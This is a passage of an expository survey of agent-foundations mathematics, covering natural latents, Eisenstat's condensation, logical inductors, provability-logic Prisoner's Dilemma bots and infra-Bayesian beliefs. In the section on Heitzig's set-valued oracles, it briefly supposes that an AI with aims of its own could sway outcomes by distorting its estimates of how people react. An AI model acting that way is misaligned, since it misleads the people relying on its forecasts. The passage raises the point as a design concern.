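*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) adds a second requirement to the idea of shared information. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observed parts of the world.

- A *mediator* is a variable that makes X₁ and X₂ independent once we know its value.
- A *redundant variable* is one that X₁ determines by itself and X₂ also determines by itself.
- A *natural latent* is both.

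The topic is a natural latent between the two words. Word 1 itself is not redundant, though it is a mediator, because once we know word 1, word 2 adds no information about it. A constant is redundant but does not mediate. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can determine the temperature from any large enough region, and distant regions are almost independent given the temperature.

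The redundant variables are exactly those at or below both X₁ and X₂ in the order, so the meet of X₁ and X₂ is always the largest one. Mediators follow the order less neatly, because a more detailed variable can be a worse mediator. For example, a constant mediates between two independent coin tosses, but a variable that records whether the tosses match does not.

The central theorem is that every mediator determines every redundant variable. Wentworth and Lorell prove it with diagrams that also track errors. When the conditions hold exactly, a short calculation is enough:

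1. Let Λ be a mediator and R a redundant variable, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Fix a value of Λ, and let p be the probability that R equals r given that value.
2. f₁(X₁) equals r with probability p, and so does f₂(X₂). Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, both equal r with probability p².
3. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always the same, so both equal r with probability p.
4. Hence p = p², so p is 0 or 1. Knowing Λ therefore leaves no uncertainty about R.

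A natural latent is redundant, so every mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator. It is also a mediator, so it determines every redundant variable, which makes it the largest redundant variable. Any two natural latents determine each other, so they differ only in the labels of their values.

An exact natural latent therefore exists only if the meet of X₁ and X₂ mediates between them, and in that case the natural latent is the meet. The noisy bit has no exact natural latent, because the meet of X and Y is a constant, and a constant cannot mediate between dependent variables. It also has no smallest mediator, because X and Y are both mediators and only a constant ranks below both.

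### Translating between two models

Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, each of which is a mediator. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator Bob uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is the smallest mediator, so Bob's latent determines it. Conversely, if every mediator Bob could use determines Alice's latent, then X₁ and X₂ each do, since Bob could use either one as his latent. Alice's latent is therefore redundant, and since it is also a mediator by assumption, it is natural.

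In the example with the words, Alice's concept might be the topic. Bob's might be word 1, or the topic together with some irrelevant fact, and either way a rule recovers Alice's concept from Bob's. If Alice's concept were word 1 and Bob's were word 2, neither could translate the other's concept.

This bears on whether people can understand the concepts inside an AI system. If a human concept is natural, then a system contains enough information to recover it, provided that the system makes the same predictions and its latents fully explain the connection between the two parts of the world. The system's latents may also contain a great deal that the human concept leaves out, so the human concept may not be enough to recover them. People would also still need to find which part of the system to look at. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to work out which words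 refer to which natural latents.

### A coin of unknown bias

Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the theorem needs a version that allows errors. Write H(A | B) for the average uncertainty about A once we know B, and I(A; B | C) for the mutual information between A and B once we know C. Then

H(R | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂).

The terms on the right measure how far Λ is from mediating and how far R is from being redundant. If they are all small, Λ almost determines R.

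In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority side in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it and the second leaves an average uncertainty about it of 0.058 bits, nearly all from coins that are close to fair.

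The bias therefore determines the majority side to within 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell's general formula counts the larger redundancy error twice and gives a bound of 0.12 bits. The actual value is about 0.04 bits, so neither bound is far off.

However, neither variable in this example is a natural latent. The majority side does not mediate, because even when we know that both batches are mostly heads, 900 heads in one make about 900 likely in the other. The bias is not redundant, because 1,000 flips determine it only to within about three percentage points.

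### Stochastic and deterministic latents

A looser definition suits the bias better. A *stochastic* natural latent is a mediator for which each part of the world gives as much information about the latent as both parts together, but neither part has to determine it. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* introduced the stricter kind, called *deterministic*.

Under the looser definition, the bias has a moderate error. A second batch of flips halves the variance of Carol's estimate, which amounts to half a bit of information regardless of batch size. This applies to each batch, so the bias's errors total one bit. The two batches have about 3.9 bits of mutual information, so the bias accounts for their connection fairly well.

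Stochastic latents are easier to find in data, because a researcher can look for three variables where each mediates between the other two. But a stochastic latent can contain any amount of irrelevant noise, so it is not unique. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists whose error is at most some constant times as large, and they offered $500 for a proof. The conjecture is easy to show when the errors are zero, because the meet is then a deterministic natural latent.

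In August 2025 they announced their own proof, with a constant of 9, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. It had two main steps:

1. Replace the latent with a random value drawn from its distribution given X₂ alone. X₁ then reveals nothing about the new latent beyond what X₂ reveals.
2. Among latents with this property, take one whose remaining errors cannot all be improved. Any two of its values that could occur with the same observation turn out to make identical predictions, so we can merge them. After merging, the observation determines the latent.

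Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen tried to improve the constant and found, after about 20 hours of work, that step 1 fails because redrawing the latent can multiply its errors by an arbitrarily large factor (*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*).

Harwood and Gillen still believed the conjecture and tested it numerically. The noisy bit has two obvious deterministic latents. A constant has an error of 0.53 bits, because it leaves X and Y as dependent as before, and a copy of X has an error of 0.47 bits, because Y does not determine it. The best stochastic latent has a somewhat smaller error. Over many distributions of this kind, they never found the best deterministic latent's error to be more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic latent.

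Constants and copies are not always good enough. If two 20-bit strings share their first ten bits and are otherwise random, a constant and a copy each have an error of ten bits, while the shared ten bits are an exact natural latent.

In August 2026, after about a month of work with language models, David Lorell published a new proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that a constant of 1,771 is enough for any two observables with finitely many values. Both the deterministic and the stochastic errors are sums over the three conditions. Another researcher had independently written the conjecture in Lean, and Lorell's proof also established that version, so the computer is unlikely to have checked the wrong statement.

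Other contributors then lowered the constant to 698 and later to 96. Lorell's numerical tests had suggested that the best constant was about 1.84, but a further result showed that it is at least 1.948. Contributors also extended the theorem to more than two observables, with a constant that depends on how many there are.

The size of the constant matters in practice. For Carol's coin, the theorem now guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits. This bound is not useful, because a constant latent has an error of only 3.9 bits. If the true constant is about 2, some way of rounding off the data would have a total error of about two bits, which would improve on the constant latent.

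A stronger version of the conjecture is false. It would require the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, and would limit only the redundancy errors. For the noisy bit, a latent that reveals X one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank mediates slightly better than a constant and has a redundancy error of 0.0047 bits. Any deterministic latent that mediates as well has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, a hundred times as much. This ratio grows without bound as the stochastic latent reveals X less often.

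### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but most things we observe share different information with different neighbours. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) therefore gives each latent a set of observed variables that it is about. Each observed variable must be recoverable from the latents whose sets include it. Harwood's *Condensation* (2026) explains the definitions for readers who found the original hard.

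Eisenstat scores a set of latents by how much we must read to answer questions. Abram Demski compares the latents to notebooks labelled with topics. A clerk who receives a question about several topics fetches every notebook labelled with at least one of them, and the score is the total amount of text in those notebooks. If one notebook's label includes every topic on another's, the clerk always fetches the broader notebook along with the narrower one, so the narrower one needs to contain only what the broader one leaves out.

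The cost can never be lower than the joint entropy of the variables in the question. A *perfect condensation* achieves this minimum for every question. Kirchner compares three ways of storing a list of three words:

- *separate* stores each whole word under its own number;
- *shared* stores the topic under {1, 2, 3}, and one further bit for each word under its own number;
- *misfiled* stores the topic under {2, 3}, so the notebook for word 1 must contain the whole word.

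| Question | Minimum | Separate | Shared | Misfiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 bits | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 bits | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 bits | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the shared scheme is perfect. The others make the clerk read the topic more than once.

### When two condensations agree

Eisenstat's main theorem is about two perfect condensations of the same observed variables. For any set of those variables, the latents that one condensation stores under that set and all sets containing it together determine the latents that the other stores under the same sets, and vice versa.

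The theorem would be false for single latents. One model might record whether word 2 is "cat or hammer", and another whether it is "cat or saw". Neither record determines the other, but anyone who also knows the topic can convert between them. Both models store the topic under a larger set, so the theorem includes the topic in the comparison.

Perfect condensation is possible only if every observed variable determines all the latents that are about it and the latents satisfy certain independence conditions. Like the exact meet, it therefore fails when there is noise. Some distributions have no condensation that is even close to perfect. Suppose the four states of the device are equally likely, and the observed variables are low/high, even/odd and outer/inner. Any two of these variables are independent, so a latent that each of them determines separately must be constant. Each variable then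 needs its own one-bit notebook. Answering a question about all three requires reading three bits, although two bits are enough to identify the state.

A more general theorem covers imperfect condensations. It shows how well a collection of latents from one model can be recovered from a slightly larger collection in the other. The error depends on how far the scores are from the minimum and on how dependent the latents are. In a 2026 list of open problems, Eisenstat wrote that the known examples of nearly perfect condensation are rather artificial, and that scenes with structure at several overlapping scales, such as a tree and its branches, may not fit the current definition.

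In March 2026, Gillen and Daniel Chiang worked out how condensation relates to natural latents. Suppose the first two words are also in the same language, either English or French, while the third is always in English. Topic and language together are a natural latent between words 1 and 2, and the topic alone is a natural latent between words 1 and 3. No natural latent covers all three words, because words 1 and 2 are still dependent given the topic, and the language they share can't be inferred from word 3. A condensation stores the topic under {1, 2, 3} and the language under {1, 2}.

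Gillen and Chiang showed how to go from one theory to the other:

- For any group of observed variables, the latents that are about more than one of them together form a *weak* natural latent, one that we can recover from all but one of the variables. In the example, any two words reveal both topic and language.
- If the variables in the group share almost nothing beyond the latents that are about all of them, those latents form an ordinary natural latent.
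- Any natural latent gives a condensation, with at most twice the error. We store it under the full set and each observed variable under its own number.

The uniqueness of natural latents is therefore a special case of Eisenstat's theorem.

### Objections

Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, reviewed Wentworth's earlier work on this subject in 2023. Soares shared its aim of finding concepts that any capable mind would use, as anyone predicting a gas's behavior uses its energy. But the theorem available at the time applied only to infinitely many variables, and Soares could not derive a version for finitely many. The theorem therefore did not apply to a concept such as "window", since there are only finitely many windows.

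The newer theorems answer that objection because they apply to as few as two variables and have explicit error bounds. They do not resolve another of Soares's doubts. If the concept of a window consists of what we can infer about one window from the others, we seem to need the concept already to know which objects to compare. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. Demski similarly observes that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme on them. The theorems show how agreement about parts leads to agreement about latents, but not how agents come to agree about the parts.

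Demski raises two more doubts about condensation as a model of thought. It counts only the effort of retrieving information, not of computing with it. It also depends on questions about several variables arriving together. If they arrived one at a time, retrieval would take just as little effort with each answer stored separately, and there would be no reason to have shared concepts.

The assumption that Bob's latents mediate perfectly is also strong. A neural network could predict well even if the internal variables a researcher examines don't explain every connection between its observations. The approximate theorem allows for this, but only if the unexplained part is small.

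### A test on neural networks

Wentworth and Lorell point to signs that different networks form similar concepts, such as the success of merging parts of separately trained networks. This evidence is consistent with their theory, but it does not test whether the shared concepts are natural latents.

Kirchner calculated condensation scores for concepts taken from small language models, including GPT-2 small:

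1. The model read 50,000 short passages, and Kirchner recorded its activations at the last word of each.
2. Three methods each produced a set of directions in the activations. They were a sparse autoencoder, principal component analysis (which finds the directions of greatest variation) and random choice.
3. Kirchner turned each direction into a yes-or-no feature and assigned it to the positions in the passage with which it correlated.
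4. The score showed how many bits the most informative features saved, compared with storing every word separately.

On artificial data with seven known features, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86 per cent of the best possible saving. It also scored best when its features were active 15 per cent of the time, the true rate. On the openings of children's stories, it beat principal component analysis, which beat random directions. Its top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a".

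The methods ranked differently in a task where GPT-2 saw five random words, then the first word again, and had to continue with the second. The shared information was which of 50 words came first. The sparse autoencoder used each of its four features for a single word that appeared about 2 per cent of the time. Principal component analysis split the words into larger groups and saved more bits. On random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately.

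These results suggest that the score can indicate whether a method suits the structure of the data. They do not show that different models find the same concepts. As Kirchner acknowledges, showing this would require testing Eisenstat's agreement theorem, for instance by training two autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing their best features. The experiment also depended on many choices, such as using positions in a passage as the observed variables.

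### What the order contributes

The theorem that mediators determine redundant variables means that redundant variables are functions of mediators. It is a result about probability, and its proof uses no lattice theory. The translation guarantee follows directly from the theorem, so it would also hold without lattice theory.

The meet reduces the search for an exact natural latent to one candidate, which we can compute by grouping linked values and then check for mediation. It also explains why noisy data almost never have an exact natural latent. For the same reason, it contributes little to the approximate theory, where the machine-checked theorem compares entropies.

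Condensation depends on a different order, which ranks sets of observed variables by inclusion. The agreement theorem compares everything stored at a given set or at any set containing it, so it could not be stated correctly without this order.

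## Logical induction and provability logic

Alice and Bob were uncertain about things they had not observed, but a reasoner can also be uncertain about what follows from facts it already has, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Probability theory does not allow this. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and an implied statement must be at least as probable as the statement that implies it. A perfectly coherent reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. According to *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), no computer program could meet this standard for all of arithmetic. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) therefore requires coherence only in the limit, as the reasoner thinks for longer.

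### A market in sentences

Their reasoner sets prices in a market:

1. A *deductive process* publishes a finite list of proved sentences each day. The list only ever grows.
2. The reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so the price acts as a probability.
3. *Traders* are programs that buy and sell shares at these prices. An efficient trader works out its strategy for day n in a time polynomial in n, and the size of its orders must vary continuously with the prices.
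4. We value each trader's holdings in every *plausible world*. This is an assignment of "true" or "false" to all sentences that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence on today's list true.

A trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days and plausible worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that produces such prices for any deductive process.

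A logical inductor can learn a pattern long before its instances are proved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. We can prove it for input n only by running the program, which may take far more than n days. The price on day n of the statement about input n still approaches $1 as n grows. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying these statements below, say, 99 cents and profit when they are proved. But this result does not limit how long the learning takes, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

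### Why an implied sentence costs at least as much

Suppose the deductive process lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Let S be "set theory is consistent" and A be "PA is consistent". PA proves that S implies A. But if set theory is consistent, PA can neither prove nor refute either statement, so their prices never have to reach $0 or $1.

Suppose the price of S settles at 40 cents and the price of A at 30 cents. Once the list of proved sentences includes "S implies A", a trader sells a share of S, buys a share of A, and has 10 cents left over.

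| Plausible world | Value of the A share | Owed on the S share | Trader's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Only A true | $1 | $0 | $1.10 |
| Both false | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |

The trader gains at least 10 cents in every plausible world and can repeat the trade every day, so it exploits the market. The price of A must therefore settle at or above the price of S. The trader has to wait for the proof because a world where only S is true remains plausible until then, and the trader would lose 90 cents in that world.

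Prices converge for a similar reason. If the price of a sentence kept moving between 30 and 40 cents, a trader could profit forever by buying low and selling high.

### The lattice of sentences

We can rank one sentence at or below another if the axioms prove that the first implies the second. This ranking is a preorder, in which S ranks below A. If we treat provably equivalent sentences as a single element, we get a lattice called the *Lindenbaum–Tarski algebra*. The meet of two sentences is "both are true" and the join is "at least one is true". Theorems are at the top and contradictions at the bottom. Unlike the lattice of partitions, this lattice is distributive. Every sentence also has a complement, its negation. A lattice with both properties is called *Boolean*.

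Deduction is a closure operator on sets of sentences. It maps each set to the set of all sentences that follow from it, including the original ones. Adding premises never removes a consequence, and deducing from the consequences adds nothing new.

The limiting prices form a probability measure on the lattice. Theorems cost $1, contradictions cost $0, and if two sentences exclude each other, the price of their join is the sum of their prices. It follows that if S implies A, A costs at least as much as S. In that case, A is equivalent to "S or (A and not S)", whose two parts exclude each other, so the price of A is the price of S plus the price of "A and not S", which cannot be negative. The measure also ranks sentences that are incomparable in the lattice, as Aumann's utility function did for options.

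### Finding the prices

The traders' orders depend on the prices, and the reasoner must choose prices that the traders cannot exploit. A sentence can refer to its own price. Let χ be "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". If a trader bought χ whenever it cost less than 50 cents and sold it otherwise, no price would stop it trading. If the trader's orders varied continuously with the price, they would have to pass through zero between buying and selling, so at some price it would not trade.

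For any one trader, a map can be defined that adds the number of shares the trader orders of each sentence to that sentence's price, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. At a fixed point, the trader either orders nothing, buys at $1 or sells at $0 for each sentence, so it cannot profit. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point because the map is continuous and each day's orders involve finitely many sentences. To handle all traders at once, the algorithm limits each one's possible losses and combines them into a single "supertrader", which includes more traders each day. It then searches for prices close enough to a fixed point that the supertrader's total gains stay bounded.

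Suppose a trader buys 2 − 4p shares of χ at price p, where a negative number means selling. Adding this trade to the price gives the map from p to 2 − 3p, cut off at 0 and 1, whose fixed point is ½. The map reverses order, so Knaster–Tarski does not apply, and iteration from 0 alternates between 0 and 1. For a single sentence, we can fix this by adding only a tenth of the trade. The map becomes 0.2 + 0.6p, which preserves order, and iteration from 0 increases towards ½.

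Smaller steps are not enough for several sentences. Let three sentences say that a program outputs 0, 1 and 2, and suppose we know that exactly one is true. A share of each is worth $1 in total, so a sensible trader buys all three when they cost less than $1 together and sells all three when they cost more. It might order

1 − (p₀ + p₁ + p₂)

shares of each. Raising p₀ reduces its orders for the other two sentences, which lowers their new prices however small the steps are. Ranking one sentence's prices in reverse would solve the problem for two sentences. With three, at least two would still have the same direction, and raising the price of one would lower the other. We also cannot exclude this trader, because trades like these are what force the prices to become coherent.

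*Fixed Point Discussion*, an overview of fixed-point theorems for agent foundations, likewise traces logical inductors to Brouwer's theorem. It also explains Tarski's theorem but gives no example of its use in MIRI's research.

The ordered structures therefore matter to different degrees. The existence theorem needs none of the lattice theory. It also doesn't need deduction to be a closure operator, since it covers any computable list that grows. The growth matters because if the process could withdraw the proof that S implies A, the trader's safe profit could become a loss. The coherence theorem depends more on the lattice. Its proof uses trading arguments to establish the rules for theorems, contradictions and mutually exclusive sentences, then uses a 1964 result by Haim Gaifman to turn prices that obey these rules into probabilities for complete, consistent worlds. This second step needs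 the Boolean structure.

### Programs that prove things about each other

Order plays a larger role in another use of logic, predicting what programs will do when they can read each other's source code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then a trivial difference in the code would prevent cooperation. If two programs instead simulate each other, neither simulation ever ends.

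In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied programs that look for proofs. *FairBot* cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA proves only true statements, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection also seems possible. The theorem states that if PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then PA proves φ. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If φ is provable, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. PA can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it proves φ.

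*Provability logic*, the study of statements built from "it is provable that", gives a general method for such matches. The method uses a chain of possible worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each world, "φ is provable" is true exactly when φ is true at every lower-numbered world.

1. Start at world 0. There are no lower worlds, so every statement of the form "φ is provable" is true.
2. Use these statements to work out what each program does at this world.
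3. Move up one world and work out which provability statements are still true.
4. Repeat until none of them changes. The programs' actions at that point are what they really do.

In the table, C means "cooperates" and D means "defects". CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects.

| Program and opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Higher worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each FairBot against the other | C | C | C | C |
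| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

Both FairBots cooperate at world 0 because everything counts as provable there. At every higher world, each FairBot cooperates because its opponent cooperates at all lower worlds. DefectBot defects at world 0, so "DefectBot provably cooperates" is false from world 1 onwards, and FairBot defects at those worlds.

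PA proves a statement of this kind only if it is true at every world. PA therefore cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because FairBot cooperates at world 0. That world represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent and so proves everything. PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, excludes world 0 and can prove that FairBot defects.

*PrudentBot* uses this difference. It cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against CooperateBot.

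The procedure always stops, because a provability statement that is false at one world is false at every higher world and so can change only once. If no statement changes in one step, none ever will, so a match that involves k such statements settles by world k. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that calculates the results efficiently.

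This algorithm passes the removal test. The order of worlds is *well-founded*, meaning that every downward path ends, so each row depends only on earlier rows and there is exactly one solution. Without the worlds, we would know only that each FairBot cooperates if the other does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy that condition, and if cooperation is ranked higher, the least fixed point is mutual defection. Löb's theorem would still show that the FairBots cooperate, but we would lose the general method for calculating matches.

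### Opponents that are slow to settle

Programs that look alike can also behave differently at particular worlds. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* described a variant that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. The variant cooperates with itself, and no opponent can exploit it. But against DefectBot it cooperates at worlds 0 and 1 and defects from world 2 onward. PA+1 excludes only world 0, so it cannot prove that the variant defects against DefectBot, and PrudentBot therefore does not cooperate with the variant.

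The same effect prevents any of these programs from doing well against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of FairBots that defect at every world up to K, whatever their opponent does. If a program defects against DefectBot and K is large enough, the FairBot looks like DefectBot until after the program has settled on defecting. The FairBot then has no proof that the program cooperates, so both defect.

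Real programs cannot search through infinitely many proofs. Barasz and colleagues note that two FairBots with a limit on proof length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents (2016)* develops a version of Löb's theorem for programs with this kind of limit. The searches may take impractically long, and the programs need reliable access to each other's code.

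### A least fixed point for predictions

The Knaster–Tarski theorem does have a use in the related problem of predictions that affect what they predict. Suppose a startup's chance of success would be 10 per cent if an AI system announced 10 per cent, and 90 per cent if it announced 90 per cent. Even a system that only answers questions could then influence the world by choosing which answer to give. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, proposes removing this choice by having the system report a set of probabilities.

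Let f(C) be the probability of the event if the system announces the set C. People might act on only some of the numbers in C, so Heitzig requires C to contain exactly the probabilities that could result:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The right side never shrinks as C grows, because a larger set has more subsets. It is therefore a monotone map on the lattice of sets of probabilities, no matter how people react. The Knaster–Tarski theorem then guarantees a least fixed point, which the system reports.

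The method works even for a self-defeating forecast. Suppose drivers avoid a bridge if the forecast chance of a traffic jam is at least 50 per cent, so there is a jam exactly when the forecast is lower. No single number is correct, and the same problem arises with a trader who abruptly switches from buying χ to selling it. Suppose also that drivers given several numbers act on their average, and that the chance of a jam without a forecast is 50 per cent.

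| Step | Set | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {} | nothing |
| 1 | {0.5} | no forecast gives 0.5 |
| 2 | {0, 0.5} | a forecast of 0.5 gives 0 |
| 3 | {0, 0.5, 1} | a forecast of 0 gives 1 |
| 4 | {0, 0.5, 1} | no change |

This answer is consistent but gives drivers little information. Answers can be more useful when a higher forecast makes the event more likely. Suppose the startup has a 20 per cent chance of success without a forecast, and a chance of 0.2 + 0.5p if p is the highest number announced. The iteration gives 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on, approaching 0.4 without reaching it. Heitzig therefore also uses lattices of intervals and lattices of closed sets, which contain their limits. On the lattice of intervals, the answer runs from 0.2 to 0.4, and announcing 0.4 as the highest number would make the chance of success 0.4.

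The lattice guarantees that an answer exists and provides the rule that selects one. The least set may leave out some self-fulfilling forecasts, so Heitzig offers a variant that includes them all. In both versions, the system must estimate how people would react to each possible answer. A system with aims of its own could influence the result by distorting those estimates.

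## Infra-Bayesianism: beliefs as ordered sets of distributions

A logical inductor deals with facts that take too long to compute, but an agent may also face a world too large to describe, if only because the world contains the agent. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete probability distribution over what will happen. The usual guarantees that it will learn to act well assume that one of these hypotheses is true, and if none is, the agent can do badly forever.

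Suppose an agent thinks a coin lands heads either 30 or 70 per cent of the time, and gives the two hypotheses equal odds. It bets on the likelier side before each toss, and on tails if the sides seem equally likely. In fact the coin alternates, starting with heads. The agent loses its first bet, raises its probability of heads to 58 per cent, and loses the second. The head and the tail cancel out as evidence, so the agent returns to equal odds and loses every later bet in the same way.

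According to the podcast AXRP (2021), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* for agents whose environment may not match any hypothesis they can consider. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions, and the agent values each option at its lowest expected value across the set. Such a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, the hypothesis "every second coin toss lands tails" is the set of all distributions that obey this rule. An agent that learned the rule could bet correctly on every second toss without modeling the others.

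### Planning for the worst member

Suppose we know only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7. A heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and a tails ticket pays $1 if it lands tails. An infra-Bayesian agent values each ticket by its worst case, which is a 0.3 chance of heads for the heads ticket and a 0.7 chance of heads for the tails ticket, so it values each at 30 cents. But it values the two tickets together at $1, because one of them is certain to pay.

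A Bayesian who thought both sides equally likely would pay up to 50 cents for either ticket. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, notes that people often make choices that no single distribution can explain. Closed convex sets of distributions, known as *credal sets*, can explain some of these choices. (A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members.)

Statisticians studied such sets long before infra-Bayesianism. One of Kosoy and Appel's main additions was a way of updating the sets that keeps an agent's plans consistent. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and the agent wins $1 if it is yellow. Otherwise, the agent learns only that the ball is not yellow and must bet on red or black, winning $1 if the bet is correct.

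If the agent plans to bet on black, it wins two-thirds of the time whatever the mix. If it plans to bet on red, it might win only a third of the time, because there may be no yellow balls. It therefore plans to bet on black. But if it then learns that the ball is not yellow and updates each distribution by Bayes' rule, the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3, so the agent switches to red.

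Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by recording, for each distribution, the agent's expected earnings from the case that did not happen. If x is the original chance of black, the yellow case was worth 2/3 − x. Betting on red is then worth 1/3 + (2/3 − x), which could be as low as 1/3, while betting on black is worth x + (2/3 − x) = 2/3, so the agent keeps to its plan. Each member of a belief is therefore a pair (m, c), where m assigns weights to the remaining outcomes and c is the fixed amount expected from the outcomes ruled out.

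### A first implementation

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In one test, the agent chose between two arms that gave 1 point with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also occasionally deducted 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The table shows median *regret*, the expected shortfall from the best policy for someone who knew the true world.

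| Actual share of risky worlds | Share the Bayesian expected | Bayesian's regret | Infra-Bayesian's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent's caution prevented large losses when the Bayesian agent's expectations were badly wrong, but it reduced performance when the world was usually safe. The test did not include a Bayesian agent that gave safe and risky worlds equal probability, which might have been just as cautious. The theory was motivated by cases where the true world is not among those the agent considers, and the test included no such cases.

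### The order on beliefs

Appel's *information order* ranks a smaller set of distributions higher, because it rules out more. The set of all distributions, which represents complete ignorance, is at the bottom. Single distributions are at the top, and no two of them are comparable.

Suppose one expert puts a coin's chance of heads between 0.3 and 0.7, and another puts it between 0.5 and 0.9. If both are right, the chance is between 0.5 and 0.7. This intersection is the join of the two beliefs. If we know only that at least one expert is right, we use the meet, the smallest closed convex set containing both beliefs, which here runs from 0.3 to 0.9. Two beliefs with no distribution in common have no join unless we add a contradictory belief at the top of the order.

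Making the meet convex can add distributions that neither expert allowed. For example, the meet of "0.3 to 0.4" and "0.6 to 0.7" contains 0.5. The added distributions do not change the value of any bet, because the lowest expected value is always at one end of the interval. But they break the distributive law, because the belief that the chance is exactly 0.5 is compatible with the meet but with neither of the original beliefs.

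### Sets and expected values

Adding a pair (m, c) to the set never affects a decision if the pair gives every bet at least as high a value as some pair already in the set, because the lowest value of each bet stays the same. The operation that adds every such pair is a closure operator.

We can also describe a belief by the values it gives to bets. For a bet that pays x on heads and y on tails, the belief that the chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7 gives

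V(x, y) = min(0.3x + 0.7y, 0.7x + 0.3y).

V is monotone, because raising a payment never lowers the value of the bet. It is also *concave*, meaning that a mixture of two bets is worth at least the same mixture of their values. For example, a heads ticket and a tails ticket are each worth 30 cents, but half of one and half of the other are together worth 50 cents.

Appel and Kosoy proved that beliefs correspond one-to-one with monotone, concave functions of this kind, under some conditions on continuity and scale. The proof has one part about order and another about convexity.

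1. For a set B of pairs, let V_B(f) be the lowest value that any pair in B gives to bet f. For a function h on bets, let G(h) be the set of pairs that value every bet at least as highly as h does. Then B ⊆ G(h) exactly when h ≤ V_B, because both mean that no pair in B values any bet below h. This is an order-reversing Galois connection. Going across and back is therefore a closure operator, and the sets it leaves unchanged match the functions of the form V_B one-to-one.
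2. Convexity shows which functions these are. Each pair's value is a flat plane over the space of bets, and the minimum of flat planes is always concave. Conversely, a concave function is the minimum of the planes that lie on or above it. The slope of each plane gives m and its height gives c. Because the function is monotone, the planes that touch it have no negative slopes, so the weights in m are not negative either.

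In the coin example, V(1, 0) = 0.3 rules out any chance of heads below 0.3, and V(0, 1) = 0.3 rules out any above 0.7, which leaves the original interval.

### Beliefs that refer to themselves

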